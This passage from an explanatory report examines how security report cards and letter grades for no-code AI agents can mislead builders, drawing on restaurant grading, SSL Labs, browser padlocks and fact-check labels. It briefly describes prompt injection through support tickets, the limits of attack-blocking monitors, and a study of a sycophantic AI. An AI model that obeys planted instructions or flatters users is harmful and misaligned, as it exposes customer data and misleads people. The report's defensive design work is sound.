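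The second statement is false and the others are true. Without a false statement, a builder who thinks everything is exposed would get a perfect score, like the people in the Chrome survey who chose "All of the above". The third statement tests whether builders understand the difference between signing in and whose account the connection uses. The fourth tests whether they think the fixes make the agent safe in general, and the rewritten finding doesn't help them answer it. If most builders get it wrong, the card should explain which risks remain after the fixes.

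The researcher should check the answers on a practice agent with invented customers, by opening its link in a browser without signing in and asking for a record. Builders could do the same with their own agents, which might convince those who don't believe the finding.

The researcher could separate understanding from heeding by randomly giving builders either the old or the new wording, in either a plain layout or one that emphasizes the fix. This would include old wording in a new design, which the Chrome experiment didn't test. The researcher would record both the builders' predictions and the settings they changed. If the new wording improved comprehension only as much as Chrome's did, from about 38% to 49%, the study would need nearly 300 builders for each wording to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. A study with a few dozen builders could still reveal misunderstandings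 that nobody had thought to include in the list of statements.

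## Turning findings into a letter grade

A builder can understand every finding on a card and still not know how worried to be about the agent as a whole. A letter grade should make that clear at a glance. To produce one, a vendor has to decide what to check, how much each check counts, how to combine the results, where to set the cut-offs between letters and what to display. Changing any of these decisions can change an agent's grade even if the agent stays the same.

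### How an exposed agent gets a B

Suppose a card scores agents from 0 to 100 in five areas. The help-desk agent gets 0 for access control, because anyone with the link can query the customer table through the builder's account. It gets 100 in the other four areas, since it has clear instructions, no passwords pasted into its configuration, no unencrypted web requests and no unused connections. If the areas count equally, its average is:

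(0 + 100 + 100 + 100 + 100) / 5 = 80

Los Angeles County gives restaurants an A for 90 points or more, a B for 80 to 89 and a C for 70 to 79. On that scale the help-desk agent gets a B. The average correctly reflects that four of the five areas are in order, but a builder will probably read a B as "fairly safe" even though strangers can still look up customers.

The choice of checks can make this worse. If the vendor adds five more areas and the agent passes them all, its average rises to 90 and it gets an A.

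Giving access control more weight helps only up to a point. Suppose an F means a score below 60 out of 100. An agent that scores zero on access control and is perfect elsewhere gets an F only if access control has more than 40% of the total weight. No more than two areas can have that much weight, so a weighted average can't make faults in three different areas each serious enough to fail an agent.

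A cap can. Under a cap, the worst finding limits the grade:

Grade = the lower of the average's letter and the highest letter that the worst finding allows

If open access to customer records caps the grade at F, the help-desk agent gets an F however well it does elsewhere. The builder learns that something needs attention now, which is more useful than learning that most things are fine.

Caps have drawbacks too. A builder who fixes nine problems out of ten still sees an F if the tenth is serious, and may decide the work was pointless. Caps also make false alarms more damaging to grades. In the earlier example with 5% of agents faulty, the scan wrongly flagged 95 sound agents. If each false alarm reduced the score for one of five equally weighted areas to zero, averaging would give those agents a B, while a cap could give them all an F.

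### How published rules treat a serious fault

Several website scanners publish their grading rules. SSL Labs, a free test from the security company Qualys, grades how well a site encrypts its connections, and Qualys' *Grades Calculation Process* describes some of the limits on those grades. Mozilla's HTTP Observatory grades the security instructions that a site sends to browsers. ImmuniWeb's *Website Security Test* and UNPWNED's *How we grade your website* set out two commercial vendors' rules. The Internet Society (2016) describes an audit that scored sites in several categories.

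| Scheme | How it combines results | Effect of a serious fault |
|---|---|---|
| SSL Labs | Scores for several categories, then caps | F for a revoked certificate |
| HTTP Observatory | Starts at 100, subtracts penalties and adds bonuses | Lost points, which bonuses can't restore if the site is below 90 |
| ImmuniWeb | Adds to and subtracts from 100, with limits for each group of checks | C at best if the site runs vulnerable software |
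| UNPWNED | Subtracts 25 points for a critical finding, 8 for high, 3 for medium and 1 for low | F for any critical finding |
| Internet Society audit | Up to 100 base points per category | Failing a major part of the security assessment fails the whole audit |

UNPWNED's point system shows why a vendor might want a cap. If it only subtracted points, a site with one critical finding would score 75, the same as a site with 25 trivial ones. UNPWNED is a small vendor and its rule is only an illustration, but the Internet Society gave the same reason for its automatic fail, that a site is only as secure as its weakest link.

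Los Angeles County ran into the problem when grading restaurants. Inspectors took four points off for each major violation, and two major violations could close a restaurant. *LA restaurants' health inspection grade curve is about to end*, from LAist, reported that a restaurant with only those two violations would still score 92 and get an A. A county official called this "confusing to the public, and quite frankly, confusing to us".

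The county responded with bigger deductions. Under the Los Angeles County Department of Public Health's *Point Deduction Modifications to the Food Official Inspection Report* (2016), a restaurant loses 11 points for two major violations, or for a closure due to sewage, vermin or lack of water. That takes it from 100 to 89. So even after the reform, a restaurant closed for sewage gets a B if inspectors find nothing else wrong, which a cap on the grade would have prevented.

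SSL Labs moved the other way, from points towards caps. Its 2009 guide scored sites in several categories. By 2013, certain faults meant an automatic F and others limited a site to a B (Ristic, 2013, *SSL Labs update increases security requirements*). SSL Labs also stopped showing the score out of 100 because it considered the letter more useful. In *SSL Labs Grading Redesign (Preview 1)* (2017), Ristic, who founded SSL Labs, described the category scores as "largely obsolete". They had worked while most of the technology looked reasonably secure, but became a complication as researchers broke one part of it after another.

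A cap on the grade still has to apply to the right findings. Two Qualys products, SSL Labs and Certificate View, can give the same site different grades because they check different things. SSL Labs simulates connections from more than 60 browsers and doesn't penalize some weak encryption methods if no browser ends up using them. Certificate View doesn't run those simulations. It also ignores revoked certificates, which get an F from SSL Labs.

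A card for agents could likewise account for what a setting exposes before capping the grade, so that missing sign-in means an F only if the agent can reach private data. Website scanners often can't make that distinction. Mozilla acknowledges in *Introducing the MDN HTTP Observatory* that software cannot determine how much risk a particular site carries. An agent scan has an advantage because it can detect which data the agent is connected to.

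### Where an A begins

The same number of points can earn different letters under different schemes. The help-desk agent's 80 points would be a B in Los Angeles but a C in Boston, where restaurants get a C for 80 or below. After Louisville lowered its cut-off for an A twice in 2011, a restaurant with 85 points got an A and one with 84 got a C.

Lenient cut-offs can make a grade useless. In November 2011, all but eight of San Diego County's 8,941 graded restaurants had an A, and those eight had a B. A food safety expert told NBC San Diego that operators lose motivation if they expect a good score whatever they do. Strict cut-offs can be just as uninformative. When Mozilla launched the Observatory in 2016, over 91% of the 1.3 million sites in its developer's scans failed, according to Softpedia. If nearly every agent gets an F, builders can't tell a dangerous agent from an ordinary one, and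 they may reasonably conclude that an F doesn't matter.

SSL Labs tries to keep its top grades hard to get by raising the standard. In *Announcing SSL Labs grading changes for 2017* (2016), Ristic describes a major review about once a year. At that time, more than 40% of monitored sites had a good configuration, but only about 3% of those had an A+. One change, described in Ristic's *Stricter security requirements for 2014* (2014), required sites to support TLS 1.2, a newer encryption protocol, to get an A when only about 20% of servers supported it.

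This approach pushes people to keep up, but their grades can fall when they have changed nothing. In 2015, SSL Labs cut the best possible grade for sites without TLS 1.2 from B to C without notice. Qualys admitted in *Increased Penalty When TLS 1.2 Is Not Supported* (2015) that this was a mistake and promised at least a month's warning in future. Two years later, the site began showing the current grade next to the one that would replace it, according to *SSL Labs Grading Changes January 2017* (2017). Qualys' *SSL Labs Grade Change for TLS 1.0 and TLS 1.1 Protocols* (2018) gave more than a year's notice of the next big change, which capped grades at B for sites that still allowed those two old protocols.

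A builder would need the same courtesy. If the help-desk agent drops from an A to a C overnight, the builder will look for something they broke. The card should show whether the agent or the grading rules changed. There may be no time for a month's notice when a new attack is discovered, but the card can still give the reason for the drop.

Ristic also complained that SSL Labs' letters had no defined meanings, which made it hard to grade consistently over the years. Basing letters on point ranges encourages this lack of definition, because a range like "80 to 89" doesn't describe the condition of the site.

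### What letters did to restaurants

The best-known evidence that letter grades change behaviour comes from restaurants. In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens, and two months later the county began issuing grade cards for restaurant windows. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Jin and Leslie studied inspections and tax records for 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998.

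Diners used the grades to choose where to eat. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue didn't depend on its hygiene score. Where cities made restaurants display the cards, revenue rose by 5.7% for those with an A and 0.7% for those with a B, and fell by 1% for those with a C.

The restaurants seem to have responded as well. Inspection scores rose by 4.4 points (5.3%) where display was compulsory and by 3.25 points where it was voluntary. The two figures may be close because restaurants in the voluntary cities expected display to become compulsory, as it did in most of them within a year.

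The rise in scores is weaker evidence than the change in revenue. Every restaurant received a card at its next inspection, so Jin and Leslie had no ungraded restaurants for comparison over the same months. Scores had also dipped after the television report, apparently because inspectors became stricter, and that dip could exaggerate the later rise. Scores can also rise without restaurants getting any cleaner. When the county removed the inspectors' overall impression from the score sheet in July 1997, scores rose by about 8 points, nearly twice the effect of the cards.

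Jin and Leslie used hospital admissions to test whether kitchens had become cleaner, and estimated that the cards reduced admissions for foodborne illness by 20%. This became a standard example of what disclosure can do. But Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found that the result did not hold up with better data and methods. One of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history had hit the south of the state before the cards were introduced. Illness then fell across Southern California, including in counties that hadn't changed their grading.

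In their 2019 reply, Jin and Leslie defended the original comparison with the rest of California but agreed that Los Angeles showed no significant decline relative to the rest of Southern California. They suggested that its cards might have improved restaurants in neighbouring counties too. That is possible, but the end of a regional outbreak is a simpler explanation. The cards may still have affected health. Ho and colleagues point out that a few outbreaks cause most of the hospital admissions, and that sounder study designs lack the statistical power to detect even substantial effects.

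### Just above the line

In San Diego's 2011 data, 703 restaurants scored exactly 90, the lowest A, and two scored 89. New York's scores also clustered just inside the A range after the city introduced letter grades in July 2010. New York counts penalty points, so 13 is the worst A and 14 the best B. The number of inspections ending with 13 points rose from 1,424 before grading to 3,923 afterwards, while the number ending with 14 fell from 1,784 to 1,416.

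Makofske (2017), in *Mandatory Disclosure, Letter-Grade Systems, and Corruption*, used 140,163 Los Angeles inspections to test whether restaurants produce this pattern honestly, by cleaning just enough to get an A. For eleven kinds of violation, inspectors could take off two or four points depending on severity. When that decision determined the letter, restaurants were 28% to 40% more likely to get the smaller deduction, even compared with slightly cleaner restaurants whose letter wasn't at stake. Makofske estimates that inspectors may have raised as many as 5,921 scores (4.2%) into a higher grade.

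The pattern held for all eleven violations, including poor handwashing, which costs almost nothing to fix. About two-thirds of the restaurants that got a borderline A did so only once in two years, which would be odd if they were aiming for it. Makofske blames the letters, because a single point matters far more at 89 than at 95. He would prefer restaurants to post their scores instead.

SSL Labs removed its scores for the opposite reason, to focus people on the letter. Showing the number makes the cut-off matter less, but it also encourages people to take seriously small differences that may be mostly noise. New York's inspection rules were so detailed that 30 fresh mouse droppings in one area counted six points against a restaurant and 31 counted seven. Yet a restaurant's score at the start of one inspection cycle explained less than 2% of the variation in scores at the start of the next,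 compared with about a quarter in San Diego. A New York restaurant that scored in the A range had a 37% chance of scoring there again next time, and one in the C range had a 20% chance of moving up to an A.

No inspector scores an agent scan, so sympathy can't raise a builder's 89 points to 90. But some scanners give different verdicts on the same files, so a builder just below a cut-off could keep scanning until the grade improved. A builder could also turn on sign-in to get the grade, publish the agent and then turn sign-in off again. San Diego gave restaurants a similar opportunity by letting them pay for a new inspection, and nearly a quarter of those that had fallen below 90 regained their A within a day. A card can prevent some of this by grading the agent again whenever a setting changes, and by requiring a specific repair before lifting a cap on the grade.

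### Working towards an A+

Restaurants had a commercial reason to care about their letter grades, since customers could see them. But a builder may be the only person who sees an agent's grade. Builders are more like website owners, many of whom scan their own sites to find out what to fix.

Mozilla credits the Observatory's success partly to the way it "gamifies" security, and describes developers' enthusiasm for getting an A+. By July 2024, people had used it to run 47 million scans of 6.9 million websites, an average of nearly seven per site. Owners checking their sites again after fixing something could explain the repeat scans, but anyone can scan any site, and a few heavily scanned sites could account for much of the average. Mozilla also doesn't compare owners who saw a grade with owners who saw the same advice without one.

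To earn an A+ from SSL Labs, a server had to have a defence against attacks that force a connection onto an older protocol. By August 2016, 66% of servers supported the defence, which Ristic considered good uptake. Software updates may explain much of that uptake, because they can add the defence even if a server's owner has never heard of the grade.

By then the defence no longer added much security, because browsers had stopped falling back to older protocols in the way the attack required. Sites running on Microsoft's web server still couldn't get an A+, because the server didn't support the defence. An owner who wanted the top grade would have had to switch server software for little benefit. Ristic said SSL Labs would consider dropping the requirement.

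Builders could waste effort in the same way. If removing an unused connection takes one click and raises the average as much as restricting access to the customer table, a builder who wants a better letter will remove the connection first. The HTTP Observatory partly guards against this by counting bonus points only for sites that already have 90 without them. A cap is a stronger safeguard, because no number of easy fixes can raise the grade above it while the serious finding remains.

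### A letter or a short list

Letters are quick to read, and most people already know roughly what they mean. In a 2011 survey of 502 New Yorkers, 70% had noticed the grades in restaurant windows, and most of those said they at least sometimes considered them when deciding where to eat. Fewer people would probably read an inspection report.

That helps someone choosing between products. Nutri-Score, a label on food packaging in several European countries, gives each product a letter from A to E so shoppers can compare two cereals without reading the nutrition tables. The letter has the same weakness as an average, since fibre can offset some of the sugar. Security labels for connected devices such as cameras also help buyers choose. Some of these labels give a grade, some only certify that the device passed, and others list facts such as how long the manufacturer will provide updates.

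A builder, though, needs to know what to change in an agent rather than which agent to choose. For the help-desk agent, a pass mark would be enough to decide whether to let it through a publish gate, and a grade would show roughly how unsafe it is, but only a finding identifies the database connection as the problem.

*Digitizing Disclosure*, a study of restaurant hygiene scores on the review site Yelp, comes closest to comparing a letter grade with a list of findings. It found that posting San Francisco's scores reduced diners' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to higher-scoring ones. Yelp then added an alert to the pages of restaurants with poor conditions and high-risk violations. Purchase intentions fell by a further 9%, and the alert made restaurants less likely to receive a second one.

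A plain message about the worst cases therefore had an effect beyond that of the score already on the page. The alert was probably more noticeable as well as clearer, so the study can't show which difference mattered. The score was also a number rather than a letter, and the restaurants risked losing customers. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a summary grade is enough by itself.

Mozilla made a related change to the Observatory in 2024, so that it shows all its recommendations together instead of one at a time. Owners can now see more easily how much there is to do, but Mozilla hasn't reported whether they fix more as a result. A long list could discourage a builder with no security training, so a card might show the two or three most serious findings and link to the rest.

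Letters are more useful to people who look after many agents. An administrator with 400 agents can sort them by grade and start with the Fs. Colleagues deciding whether to use an agent might also want to see its grade. The restaurant evidence suggests that an audience gives people a reason to improve, though an audience also gives them a reason to game the grade. The company can show the letter to everyone, whereas an attacker could learn exactly what to try from a public list of findings.

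For the builder, then, the findings should come first, and the letter should follow from the worst of them. The letters could also have the defined meanings that Ristic wanted:

| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| F | People outside the organization can read or change private data |
| C | Colleagues can reach data they have no permission to see |
| B | The scan found only minor problems, such as an unused connection |
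| A | The scan completed its checks and found nothing |
| No grade | The scan could not complete its checks |

The last row follows Certificate View, which shows "N/A" when it lacks the information for a grade. The scale is a sketch and leaves out faults that don't expose data, such as an agent that can spend money without approval.

These definitions also largely solve the problem of invisible progress. The help-desk agent would start with an F, rise to a C when the builder turns on sign-in, and rise above a C once the database connection runs on each user's own account. Under the five-area average, it would have started with a B. If turning on sign-in earned half the points for access control, that step would have raised the grade to an A, even though colleagues could still read the whole customer table.

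## What a clean grade leads people to believe

Suppose the help-desk builder turns on sign-in and sets the database connection to use each person's own account. The scan finds nothing else wrong, and the card shows an A. But the agent still reads tickets and sends email, which leaves it open to prompt injection.

The builder should be more confident after a clean grade, because the scan has ruled out some real problems. They are over-reassured if they become more confident than the scan justifies. They might assume that the A grade covers planted instructions, or that the email action is safe because the card has no warning about it. These beliefs become dangerous if they change what the builder does next, such as connecting the payroll system or skipping a security review.

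There is good evidence that people read too much into clean signs, and some evidence that they read too much into the absence of a warning. It's much less clear that this changes their behaviour. Nearly all of the research is about websites and news headlines, not agents.

### What people thought the padlock meant

From the 1990s, browsers showed a padlock for any site that encrypted its connection. Encryption stops other people on the network from reading what someone sends to the site, but a fraudulent shop can encrypt its connection as easily as a real one.

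In *It builds trust with the customers*, von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark asked 1,880 Chrome users in the United States what the padlock meant. Respondents could tick several answers from a list. Most (70%) correctly ticked that the connection was secure, but 51% ticked that it was safe to enter data on the site. Only 11% expected a secure connection and nothing more.

The 11% figure probably makes people look more confused than they were. It counts anyone who also ticked "the website is secure" as mistaken, though some may have meant that the connection is secure. A list of plausible answers also encourages people to tick too many. The 51% who thought it was safe to enter data are better evidence of misunderstanding, because a padlock can't show that entering data is safe.

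The padlock also affected whether people said they would buy something. The researchers, who all worked at Google, showed respondents a picture of an unfamiliar online shop with a randomly assigned padlock, neutral settings icon or no icon. With the padlock, 74% said they would probably continue with their order, compared with 53% for the settings icon and 50% for no icon.

Some of that gap may exist because people were alarmed that a familiar sign was missing. About a quarter of the people who didn't get a padlock mentioned that it was missing, and only around a fifth of those would have continued. But misunderstanding the padlock seems to matter too. Among people who mentioned seeing it, 88% of those who misread its meaning found the shop trustworthy, compared with 75% of those who understood it. The researchers didn't control who understood the padlock, so other differences between the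 two groups could explain this.

Google replaced Chrome's padlock in September 2023. According to 9to5Google's *Chrome replacing HTTPS lock icon as part of Material You redesign* (2023), the company gave the 11% figure as one reason, and added that nearly all phishing sites had a padlock too. By then, more than 95% of pages loaded in Chrome on Windows used encryption, so the padlock no longer distinguished one site from another. Google chose a settings icon because it doesn't suggest that a site is trustworthy and is more obviously clickable. Chrome continued to mark unencrypted sites as insecure.

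It is probably even easier to read too much into a letter grade than into a padlock, which stood for one technical fact. A grade is supposed to summarize an agent's safety, so a builder has good reason to think it covers the main risks. The students who reviewed agent skills read too much into clean code even without a grade.

### Headlines without a warning

People don't often think about a missing warning when they have no other warnings to compare it with. In the padlock survey, only 6% of respondents mentioned the absence of a warning when they judged the shop. A report card gives people that comparison, because it puts warnings on some parts of an agent and not on others.

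Fact-checkers create the same contrast when they label some false headlines but don't have time to check the rest. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) tested whether these labels make people believe the unlabelled headlines more. In the first experiment, 5,271 people rated the accuracy of 24 headlines, half of them false. One group saw no labels, and the other saw "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" on six of the twelve false headlines.

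On a scale from 0 to 1, the label lowered the average rating of false headlines from 0.220 to 0.187. The average for false headlines without a label rose slightly, to 0.229. Both effects are small, and participants' comments suggest that many didn't notice the label or didn't understand it.

In the second experiment, 1,568 people said which headlines they would consider sharing on social media. One group saw a large red "FALSE" stamp on 12 of 16 false headlines. Another group saw the "FALSE" stamps and also a "TRUE" stamp on 12 of 16 true headlines.

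| Share of headlines people would consider sharing | No stamps | "FALSE" stamps only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, stamped "FALSE" | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, no stamp | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, no stamp | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |
| True, stamped "TRUE" | – | – | 46.0% |

When the only stamps were "FALSE" stamps, people became more willing to share false headlines that had no stamp. When true headlines were stamped as well, this effect disappeared and even reversed slightly. It was then clear that nobody had checked the unstamped headlines.

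It can be reasonable to believe an unlabelled headline more. Pennycook and colleagues show this with a model of how a rational person would update their beliefs. In a simplified version, which assumes that fact-checkers never make mistakes, call the share of headlines that are true *q* and the share of false headlines that get a label *c*. Then:

Chance that an unlabelled headline is true = *q* / (*q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *c*))

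In the second experiment, half of the headlines were true and three-quarters of the false ones had a stamp. An unstamped headline therefore really was more likely to be true than an average headline, with a chance of 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25), or 80%, compared with 50%.

The mistake, then, is to overestimate *c*. For a report card, *c* is the share of faulty agents that the scan catches, which a builder usually doesn't know. In the earlier example, the scan looked for only three of ten faults. A builder who assumed that it looked for all ten would put the chance of a hidden fault at 4.5%, when it is about 25%.

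People may overestimate *c* even after somebody explains it. The researchers told the group that saw only "FALSE" stamps that some unstamped headlines had not been checked. Even so, 38.3% of that group said that fact-checkers had verified the unstamped headlines, compared with 16.0% of the group that saw both stamps.

This can cancel out the benefit of warnings. The "FALSE" stamp made people less willing to share stamped headlines, by about 14 percentage points, but more willing to share unstamped ones, by about 6. At that rate, stamping fewer than about a third of false headlines would increase the sharing of false news overall. A scan that misses most faults could have the same problem, but builders may not react to findings as people react to headlines, since a finding about sign-in doesn't obviously imply anything about email.

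Both experiments come from the same team, used online workers and measured what people said they would do or believe. The British Psychological Society describes a later analysis of 21 studies with 14,133 people, in which warning labels worked even on people who had little trust in fact-checkers. That further supports using warnings, but it doesn't establish how people treat items without them.

### Whether confidence changes what people do

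Beliefs can change without much effect on behaviour. In the experiment on sycophantic AI, labels lowered people's trust in the system but hardly affected how much its advice swayed them.

Google tested whether a different clean sign in browsers affected people's behaviour. If a company proved its legal identity, it could get an extended-validation certificate for its website, and Chrome then displayed its legal name beside the web address. Like the padlock, the name wasn't evidence that the company was honest. *The Web's Identity Crisis* (Thompson, Shelton and colleagues, 2019) compared 1% of users of Chrome's standard version, for whom Google had hidden the name, with another 1% who still saw it, over two weeks in January 2019. Each group included millions of copies of the browser.

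Hiding the name made almost no difference. People submitted about 43.5 forms per 100 page visits in both groups. When Chrome offered to fill in their saved card details, they accepted 55.5% of the time with the name and 55.9% without it. They also spent about as long on the pages and downloaded about as many files.

Among the 20 most visited sites with these certificates, one had reliably fewer visits per person when the name was hidden (14.3) than when it was shown (18.6). The researchers couldn't adjust for how much people browsed overall, so the difference may have nothing to do with the name.

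This null result is convincing, but it doesn't show that clean signs are harmless. Both groups could see the padlock, so the experiment tested only the effect of adding the company's name. Hardly anyone seems to have noticed the name. Thompson and colleagues also showed 1,242 people in the United States and Britain a login page for PayPal or the bank HSBC and asked how comfortable they would feel logging in. Some saw the wrong country, such as Russia or Brazil, beside the company's name, and they felt no less comfortable than the others. At most 2% of those who explained their answer mentioned the certificate, while 16% to 35% mentioned the padlock or another sign of encryption.

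A builder who opens a report card to see an agent's grade will notice it. The experiment is more relevant to Copilot Studio's green shield, which builders can easily overlook.

Other research suggests that clean signs sometimes affect behaviour. Von Zezschwitz and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Ma and colleagues in which more people clicked phishing links or entered passwords on phishing sites when they saw signs of encryption. But they also cite the 2007 bank experiment by Schechter and colleagues, in which every participant entered their password even after the researchers had removed the padlock. The two results are compatible, because someone who doesn't notice that a padlock is missing may still be reassured when one is there.

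The cancer-image study described earlier is closer to a report card, because its software gave a verdict on each image. Participants looked at the evidence themselves and still missed more cancers after a clean verdict. A builder often can't inspect the evidence, so the verdict can probably influence them more.

Doctors worry that a patient with a negative screening result may later ignore a symptom. A researcher could test whether a clean card has a similar effect on builders by giving half of them a clean card for a practice agent and the other half no card. A few days later, the agent's log would show an email to an unfamiliar outside address. If builders with the clean card were less likely to investigate, the card would have discouraged them from checking. The researcher could also count how many builders in each group connected new data or shared the agent more widely, though some extra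 sharing would be reasonable after a good scan.

### Who asks for a seal

A clean sign can also mislead people because of who chooses to get it. In the 2000s, websites could pay an organization such as TRUSTe for a privacy seal to display. If a seal is easy to get, it may be most attractive to sites that need help looking trustworthy, a problem economists call adverse selection.

In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) tested for adverse selection using SiteAdvisor's data on about half a million popular websites. The company gave each site's sign-up form a unique email address and counted the junk mail that arrived. It also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned them for spyware.

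| Seal | Popular sites with the seal | Untrustworthy sites among them | Untrustworthy sites among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | 924 | 5.4% | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine | 287 | 1.0% | 2.5% |

A site with TRUSTe's seal was more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as a site without it. The difference shrank but remained when Edelman looked only at sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests.

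A seal is evidence of trustworthiness only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. In Edelman's data, 0.17% of trustworthy sites had TRUSTe's seal, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy sites. A visitor who knew this would have trusted a site slightly less after seeing the seal.

TRUSTe relied largely on sites' self-assessments. It had revoked only two certifications in ten years, and none of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 had led it to require a change from a member. BBBOnLine, run by the Better Business Bureau, checked applicants more thoroughly, and its seal did not have the same problem. But only three sites with its seal were untrustworthy, too few to show reliably that the seal was a good sign. Thorough checks were also slow. BBBOnLine reported only 631 certificates and later closed the programme to new applicants.

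In its reply to an earlier version of the study, TRUSTe (2006) said that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. Both claims could be true without contradicting Edelman, because TRUSTe's rules were mainly about privacy policies, and a site could rewrite its policy and still bundle spyware with its downloads. That supports TRUSTe's view that it enforced its own standards, but visitors would reasonably have expected a "trust" seal to rule out spyware. Edelman sat on the advisory board of SiteAdvisor, the company whose tests he used as the standard.

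People can keep trusting a seal of this kind for years after it stops deserving their trust. Edelman found that none of TRUSTe's first 28 members was untrustworthy, judging by the sites' later behaviour, but that by January 2006, 3.4% of its 1,554 members were. The early members may have built a reputation that later ones used. Edelman also cites Baye and Morgan's study of comparison-shopping sites, in which merchants with a seal could charge more without losing customers. This is some of the better evidence that a clean sign changes behaviour, because it involves real purchases.

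Scanning every agent automatically avoids most of this adverse selection, because builders don't decide whether to apply. It could return if a marketplace let authors choose whether to display a badge or which of several scanners to use. An author with a risky skill would have the most reason to shop around for a pass.

DuckDuckGo, a privacy-focused search company, made a browser extension that graded websites without asking their owners. *DuckDuckGo's New Extension Gives Websites A Privacy Grade*, in Tom's Hardware, describes the grade as a rating of how much a site tracked people. According to gHacks' *DuckDuckGo's new browser extensions and applications launch*, the grade combined encryption, the tracking networks on the site and a third party's analysis of its privacy practices.

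DuckDuckGo seems to have since dropped the grades. A user writing in Mozilla's *Recensioni per DuckDuckGo Privacy Essentials* asks what happened to the A to F ratings. The company doesn't appear to have explained the change publicly, so the change isn't proof that the grades misled people.

### Clean results in builders' tools

Builders may already be too confident before they see a report card. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) asked 44 professional developers to write code that connects securely to a server and code that gets a user's permission to read their Gmail inbox. Each developer did one task with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, and the other without AI. The researchers told the developers they would judge the code on security as well as on whether it worked.

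None of the programs was fully secure. After each task, the developers rated how much they agreed that they had solved it securely. They acknowledged that their code was insecure in only 11 of 88 ratings, eight from developers working without Copilot and three from developers using it. Both groups were overconfident, and the difference between them wasn't statistically significant, so the study doesn't show that AI made people overconfident.

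"Fully secure" is a strict standard, and some developers who gave a neutral answer may have had doubts. Copilot also ran on GPT-4o, which is well behind current models, and a newer assistant would probably write safer code. But the study still suggests that programmers, who have more technical knowledge than a typical no-code builder, often can't tell that their own work is insecure, even when they know that security matters. Feeling in control is also an unreliable sign of protection, since Yan's participants felt equally in control under permission systems that gave them different amounts of protection.

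On the harder task, 20 of 22 developers produced a working Gmail program with Copilot, compared with 10 of 22 without it. More people could therefore end up with a program that seemed finished, although its security was no better.

Mousavi and colleagues also asked Copilot to review the code and improve its security. For the server task, it corrected 13 of the 14 programs that might use an outdated form of encryption. For the Gmail task, it warned about unprotected passwords and access tokens but didn't mention three other flaws that were in every program. A developer who asked for this review would get sensible advice and could easily assume it was complete.

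Lovable's 2025 scan also covered less than builders probably assumed. In *The hottest new vibe coding startup may be a sitting duck* (Albergotti, 2025), employees of Replit, a competitor, describe checking 1,645 apps made with Lovable. In 170 of them, anyone could get at user information, including email addresses, financial details and access keys for paid AI services. The apps stored this information in databases run by another company, Supabase, and the builders or the AI had set the access rules badly.

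Lovable then added a scan that builders could run before publishing. According to the Replit report, the scan checked only that access controls were on, so a rule that let every visitor read every customer's record would pass. Replit's employees found the 170 exposed apps before the scan came out, so that number doesn't measure how many faulty apps passed it.

Lovable's public statements made over-reassurance more likely. In April 2025, Lovable told builders that an app made with its service was "pretty much guaranteed to be secure". In the same series of posts, it acknowledged that a badly configured database could expose data, and suggested that a person review apps with sensitive data. A builder who believed the guarantee would have little reason to pay for that review. Albergotti argues that this mixed message was a worse mistake than the flaw itself. That seems right, because a builder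 who knows about a gap can ask somebody to check it.

Gen Agent Trust Hub gave a "Pass" to a skill with no files, which is a simpler failure. According to the page, without code, scripts or instructions "there are no identifiable threat vectors", so a careful reader can work out that the scanner examined nothing. But the "Pass" is still misleading, and it appears before this explanation.

Microsoft's protection shield is meant to reassure builders as well as report problems. Its release plan describes the shield as "giving makers confidence that their agents are covered and secure". The plan also calls for clear explanations and suggested actions, such as requiring sign-in, to help builders fix problems. But confidence is a poor target, because a new version of the shield could meet it by making every builder more confident, including those with exposed agents, and that would leave the company's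 customers less safe.

The plan also includes a view of the prompt attacks that Microsoft's system blocked in particular sessions. This could help a builder understand that the attacks are real. It can't include attacks the system failed to recognize, so a long list of blocked attacks doesn't show how many got through. A better target would be for builders' confidence to match the risk, so builders with exposed agents should become less confident when they look at the shield.

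### Telling builders what the scan left out

Evidence on general notices suggests that a sentence explaining the scan's limits may do little to stop people misreading a clean grade. Many people in the headline experiment misread unstamped headlines even after the researchers had explained what a missing stamp meant. In the image-search studies described earlier, warnings about an AI model's errors had very little effect.

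Even an accurate description of a narrow check can reassure people too much. Later in the padlock survey, respondents saw the panel that opens when someone clicks the padlock, which said that the connection was secure. Among people who had noticed that the padlock was missing, the share willing to order from the shop rose from about a fifth to 78% after they saw the panel. Nothing in the panel showed that the shop would deliver the goods or protect customers' data after receiving it.

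Marking each item as checked or unchecked has better support. The "TRUE" stamps in the headline experiment did this, and they removed the implied truth effect. A card could do something similar by naming the risks that the scan didn't examine. After the help-desk builder's two repairs, it might show this instead of an A:

| Risk | Result on 3 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| People outside the company can open the agent | Checked, no problem found |
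| Colleagues can see data through the builder's account | Checked, no problem found |
| The agent can email customer records to outsiders | Not checked |
| A support ticket can contain instructions for the agent | Not checked |

The card describes the unchecked risks as specifically as the checked ones. "This scan may not detect all problems" would be true of any scan, so builders have no reason to think about it for long. The help-desk builder can ask a security team about the last row.

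This format also has drawbacks. People became less willing to share true headlines that had no stamp, and builders may similarly become wary of harmless features that the scan can't check. A long list of unchecked risks would also discourage some people, and others would learn to skip it, so the list should contain only risks that the agent could have. An agent that can't send email, for example, doesn't need a row about email. A vendor can't list kinds of attack that nobody has thought of, but it can start with known faults, such as the seven that Microsoft lists but its scan leaves out.

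No study seems to have directly tested whether showing the scan's date, as suggested earlier, reduces over-reassurance. Builders would have to notice the date and remember what they had changed since, so withdrawing the clean result after a change would be more reliable. Showing the date also doesn't help when the scan checked too little in the first place.

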